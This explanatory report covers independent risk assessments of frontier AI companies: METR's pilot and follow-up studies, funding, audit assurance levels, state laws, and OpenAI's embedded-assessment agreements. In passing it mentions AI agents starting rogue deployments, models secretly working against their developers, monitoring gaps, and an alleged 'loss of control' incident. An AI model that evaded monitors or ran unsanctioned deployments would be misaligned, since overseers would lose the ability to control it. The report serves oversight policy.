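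| Main question | Could internal agents start a rogue deployment, and could it survive? | How much is AI speeding up research, and will the acceleration continue? |
| Main evidence | METR's tests of models, a questionnaire, incidents, and a test of monitoring at Anthropic | Anthropic's benchmark scores and research data, internal documents, and about 15 interviews |
| Form of the conclusion | A limit on what rogue agents could do | An estimated rate of improvement |
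| From end of work to publication | About seven weeks | One week |

In both exercises, METR used non-public information about unreleased models, drew its own conclusions and told readers that some evidence was missing. It published much faster the second time, despite extensive redactions. But in the autumn study, METR did not reassess whether agents could start a rogue deployment, so the study can't show whether that danger had grown. METR also relied more on measurements from the company.

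The research data could start a useful series. thezvi reports that METR saw forecasts of a future model's scores and internal surveys of how much AI was helping each team. If METR returns to Anthropic, it can compare those forecasts with the model's actual scores and repeat the calculation of acceleration using the same dates, index and choice of models. METR could do this without publishing the redacted details.

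Other work from the autumn repeated individual parts of the pilot. For example, METR and Redwood's test of OpenAI's monitoring resembled METR's earlier test at Anthropic. METR learned more about the industry from the OpenAI test, but not whether monitoring at either company had improved.

METR's November review of Anthropic's argument about automated research came closest to a true repeat, because METR had reviewed the same section of the previous risk report in May. But METR had far more data the second time, so better evidence may explain part of the change in its view. The November review also concerned models from 15 July, nearly four months before it appeared, which is long enough for time horizons to almost double.

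Terms of access are likely to keep changing. Jurkovic and colleagues, for example, expected different terms after their lightweight October review. The new terms may be better, but a reader comparing two reports needs to know what each team could see. One practical solution is for the assessor to record which of its new conclusions it could have reached with the old access, and compare only those with the previous round.

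METR is also changing its method. It now recommends assessing three subjects: alignment, including whether training may be hiding evidence of worse behaviour; control, meaning whether agents could get away with serious harm; and the acceleration of AI research. The pilot covered much of the first two, and the autumn study covered the third. A future industry report organised this way could still be compared with the pilot if METR also answered the original question about rogue deployments.

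That report does not seem to have appeared. In May, 80,000 Hours expected a second round of tests to begin within a few months, but METR's list of updates included no new multi-company assessment as of 23 November 2026. The list is weak evidence by itself, because it also omits the May industry report, and METR may be working on a second round that it has not announced. The latest public conclusion about all four companies therefore rests on evidence almost eight months old. If time horizons have continued to double every four months, they are now nearly four times as long as when METR stopped collecting that evidence.

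## Who requires, funds and carries out repeated assessments

METR can repeat its pilot only if the companies give it access again, and no law requires them to, so a company that disliked its first report can decline a second. METR could also run short of money or staff. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, a post about METR's plans, lists several factors that its work as an auditor depends on, including whether companies are willing, whether governments would rather do audits themselves, and whether METR can hire enough people without neglecting its top priority, developing the science of evaluation.

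Repeated assessments can also bias the findings. An assessor who hopes to return in six months has more reason to call a serious weakness moderate than one who visits only once, and outsiders would struggle to notice because the company report is private. The strength of this incentive depends on who pays the assessor, who can end the arrangement and whether anyone else could do the work.

### Donations, free tokens and a small staff

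METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments. Its money comes from foundations, pooled charitable funds, individual donors and the UK government's AI Security Institute, plus a small amount from a contract to advise the European AI Office on technical aspects of loss of control. METR also can't accept donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction, so a developer's staff can't fund the assessment of their own employer.

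Money is not the immediate constraint. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, more than four times the roughly $15 million that METR (2025) had sought for its three main programmes in 2026. The money may have to last several years, and it also pays for research on AI capabilities and investigations of incidents.

With $71 million, METR could probably pay for the public models that developers now let it use for free. It could not buy access to unreleased models, because nobody sells that access. Donations therefore protect METR if a developer threatens to withdraw financial support, but METR still needs developers' cooperation to assess unreleased models.

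There is some evidence that METR has not softened its findings. In May 2026, METR told Anthropic and the public that the company's risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic later gave METR more access. But Anthropic publicly favours outside evaluation, so its reaction is weak evidence of how a more reluctant company would respond to the same finding.

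Staff are scarcer than money because a single assessment takes so much skilled work. METR's website names 25 technical staff besides its leaders, and six METR employees have access to Anthropic's systems. Six people at each of the four companies in the pilot would make 24, nearly the whole technical staff, who also design the tests and investigate incidents. METR's June progress report does describe strong interest from candidates, and it lists new researchers from leading PhD programmes, an experienced chief operating officer and several contractors who became full-time employees.

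AI agents can do some of the reading, but they don't yet replace experienced staff. Ryan Greenblatt, who used agents in the summer's investigation at OpenAI, wrote that their output was "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand" (Mother Jones, *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all*, 2026).

### Paid auditors and government assessors

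If companies paid for their own assessments, the budget would grow with the number of companies, and nobody would have to persuade donors every year. But a company might hire whichever auditor it expects to be lenient. *Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 proposal for third-party audits, would limit this with standard terms that stop companies from choosing auditors for their leniency, compulsory disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers. It also calls for urgent work on other ways of paying. For example, developers could pay into a common fund from which a public body hires the auditors, so that no developer chooses its own.

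A government assessor can have the legal power to demand evidence, which neither donors nor fees provide. US officials already use such powers to inspect nuclear plants, banks and meat producers. The main obstacle is a shortage of expertise. The European AI Office pays METR for help with methods, and the AI Security Institute funds and works with METR, so even governments that employ specialists draw on the same small group of people.

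Political decisions can also end a series of government assessments. According to ETV Bharat, the Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves, and a government assessor would find it hard to continue if the government opposed its work. An independent assessor can continue with the companies that are still willing to take part.

METR's arrangement is well suited to inventing a method, because nobody can tell METR to stop trying new things. Applying the method every six months for ten years would be harder under this arrangement, since companies would have to keep agreeing to take part even when the findings are bad. A lasting series of assessments probably needs a law requiring companies to take part, and assessors whose income does not depend on the company they assess.

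### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* is the most detailed plan for repeated third-party assessments. Its corresponding author is Miles Brundage of the institute AVERI, and its 47 other authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, all of which assess frontier developers. The plan would create a lot of work for such organisations, although the listed authors do not necessarily endorse every claim in the paper or speak for their employers.

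The plan's AI Assurance Levels (AALs) show how far readers can rely on an audit's conclusions:

- AAL-1 corresponds to the best current practice. The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can speak mainly about one particular system. The paper recommends it as the starting point for frontier AI in general.
- At AAL-2, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risk across the whole company. The paper wants the leading developers to aim for this level soon.
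- AAL-3 takes still fewer assumptions for granted, but auditors do not yet have the techniques or organisations to reach it.
- At AAL-4, the auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company. This is also out of reach for now.

A high AAL means that the audit's findings are reliable, not that the company is safe. For example, an AAL-4 audit could show beyond reasonable doubt that a developer's safeguards are terrible.

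METR's pilot covered whole companies and used non-public information, as an AAL-2 audit would. But at three of the four companies, METR relied heavily on what staff told it about monitoring, which is closer to AAL-1. Giving the industry report a single level would have hidden the difference between Anthropic and the other three, so each company's findings would need their own level.

The paper also contrasts how outsiders assessed developers at the start of 2026 with how auditors should work in future.

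| | Practice in early 2026 | Proposed practice |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Mostly separate tests of models and products | The whole company, including its hardware, governance and internal use of AI |
| Evidence | Mostly public information and public products | Secure access to models, training processes, records and staff |
| Terms | Individual contracts that the public rarely sees | Standard terms and disclosed financial ties |
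| Control | Developers can influence the timing, scope and publication | The auditor chooses methods and criteria, and the company may correct factual errors |
| Lifespan | A fixed report that may soon be out of date | Conclusions that lapse when a stated assumption no longer holds |
| Risks covered | Varies with the agreement | Misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and social harms such as addiction to AI |

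The proposed lifespan rule would be especially useful for repeated assessments. METR's reassuring conclusion in May relied on agents being poor at stealth and strategy. If the report had listed this as a condition and included a test of those skills, the conclusion would have lapsed as soon as a new model passed the test, even if the next assessment was months away.

The proposal's breadth is a drawback. METR's pilot covered one kind of unintended behaviour and produced more than 300 pages. An audit of all four categories would take many more people, and the paper acknowledges that the number of auditors must grow rapidly without a loss of quality.

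To make it expensive for companies to refuse audits, the paper recommends that governments require them in their purchasing rules, especially for AI systems in defence and health. It also wants regulators to settle whether ordinary insurance covers harm from AI, since insurers that must pay for such harm have a reason to ask for audits. To improve audit quality, it proposes an accreditation programme and a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB in US accounting. The nonprofit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and government would approve its standards.

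### The argument for leaving it to developers

The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, prefers to let each company decide when an outside assessment is worthwhile and how deep it should go. Its members' policies also leave them this discretion. GovAI quotes Anthropic and Google DeepMind as promising external evaluations "as appropriate", and OpenAI as promising them "when available and feasible".

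The companies have an obvious interest in this position, but there is a good argument for it. Few people can do the work and there are no settled standards, so requiring a full annual audit of every developer could take up those people's time with models that pose little danger. Auditors under pressure to complete dozens of such audits would probably resort to checklists, a risk that *Frontier AI Auditing* also identifies. The Forum's idea of targeted checks for low-risk models is sensible.

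If a company decides when to be reviewed, it can skip the quarter in which its monitoring broke down, and readers of the published reviews will see only the good quarters. Rules could instead set the review dates and a short list of questions that every developer must answer, and let companies choose how much deeper the reviews go. This would need fewer assessors than full annual audits and still produce results that readers can compare.

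### What the law requires, and from when

| Rule | Date | Duty involving outside assessors |
|---|---|---|
| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Published in 2025, for companies that sign it | Have qualified independent external evaluators test models |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Describe the use of third parties in a published safety framework, without a duty to hire any |
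| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Relies mainly on published safety frameworks and reports of incidents |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Annual audits from 2028 | Hire a third party each year to audit compliance, and describe the use of third parties in a published framework |

The EU's Code has the most direct requirement for testing. Its signatories must "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations", as quoted by GovAI. The Code exempts models similar to one already shown to be safe. It also exempts companies that searched for a qualified evaluator and could not find one, so a shortage of evaluators can suspend the duty altogether. The provision concerns models, so a company could satisfy it without letting anyone examine its permissions or read its monitoring logs.

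SB 315 comes closest to requiring a repeated assessment. From 2028, large frontier developers will have to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance" with the relevant section of the law. That section also requires them to publish a framework describing how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and to judge whether their safeguards work. Because the company hires its own auditor, the arrangement raises the problems of paid audits.

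A compliance audit checks whether a company met its obligations, while a risk assessment estimates how much danger remains. If a company's framework promises that automated monitors will examine 10% of its coding agents' work, and they do, an auditor who checks the company against its framework will find nothing wrong. A risk assessor would point out that 90% of the work goes unexamined, much as METR did in its advice to Anthropic on Claude Code. Conversely, an auditor could fault a company for publishing a required document a month late even if its safeguards are excellent.

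Compliance audits still have advantages as repeated assessments. They will take place every year whether or not the company expects a good result, and the questions will stay much the same until legislators change the law. An auditor may also catch a company that has stopped following its framework, which graders of public documents can't do. But an audit can be only as demanding as the duties it checks. Companies write much of their frameworks themselves, so a developer could make its next audit easier to pass by making its promises vaguer.

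Lawsuits can also uncover facts after something has gone wrong. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". These are one party's allegations. A lawsuit follows the needs of the case rather than a regular schedule, but it may reveal documents that no invited assessor has seen.

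### The pledges of September 2026

Two companies went further than the law required. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company was "unilaterally committing" to host embedded evaluators, and presented them as a way to verify that developers follow their stated safety practices. GovAI describes the commitment as an ongoing arrangement, not a single visit. Sam Altman of OpenAI then also promised independent evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed only general support.

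On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The signatories include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which are all the companies in METR's pilot. But a company could meet a general commitment to independent assessment without giving outsiders access close to an employee's.

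Anthropic had begun to act on its pledge by mid-October, when the six METR employees were in place. METR's published updates up to early November include no report from this arrangement. The study of research acceleration at Anthropic is not part of it. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the study "began well before and is separate from" the evaluators the company promised in September.

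### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It signed agreements with four organisations, each with a different task.

| Assessor | Task | Duration and publication |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
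| Transluce | Review OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks onsite, with findings for the company and the public |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by rewarding it; test the monitoring again | The second test is only preliminarily agreed |
| Goodfire | Analyse what happens inside models, to monitor and debug training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

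These assessments go deeper than most of the pilot did. OpenAI offers access to model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on the task. Apollo's team will look for attempts at subversion in training, tests and internal use, and examine whether a model's written reasoning would reveal them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work as essential to the agreement. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* also sets out the conditions its staff will work under.

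The agreement with Apollo gives assessors much less access than an employee has. OpenAI can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, and it decides in advance which staff the team may talk to. If another employee approaches the assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An engineer who thinks the monitoring is broken would have to tell the assessors with the company's knowledge, and many would probably keep quiet. Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale told NPR that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

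Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This rule keeps rumours out of the reports. Apollo may tell readers when OpenAI has declined to confirm something and how this limits its conclusions, which makes it harder for OpenAI to confirm only good news. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but it can't request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

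OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It has also published procedures for settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and observing waiting periods. But OpenAI acknowledged that METR's work would be narrower than METR had proposed in October, although a first agreement will naturally be more cautious than later ones. Mother Jones objects that OpenAI also approves the individual members of the assessors' teams in many cases.

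Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the programme falls short of Altman's pledge. He notes that OpenAI tied the programme to the White House accord and did not mention the pledge. He is right about the shortfall on the published terms, but OpenAI may not be retreating, because it calls this a first phase and the next agreements could be broader.

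Goodfire is the hardest of the four to regard as an outside assessor because the main audience for its work is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz compares the arrangement to contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down. This suggests some independence but also shows how close a developer and its assessor can become.

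With several assessors, the work depends less on METR's small staff, and one organisation may notice what another missed. But the four assessors work on different questions, under different terms and for different amounts of time, so nobody is responsible for combining their findings into one judgement about OpenAI. A company that sets separate terms for each assessor can also learn which one accepts the least access. The AI Evaluator Forum's minimum conditions for embedded assessments would help if assessors refused to work under weaker ones.

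As of early December 2026, OpenAI's programme had agreements in place but no results yet. If both assessors started on the day of the announcement, Transluce's six weeks would end in the last days of December and Apollo's four months in mid-March 2027. Both engagements have a fixed length, unlike the continuous assessment that GovAI recommends. OpenAI says more will follow, but it can decide after reading the first reports whether to invite anyone back. To repeat the pilot, METR would also need Google and Meta to take part. Both signed the accord but have no part in Anthropic's or OpenAI's arrangements.
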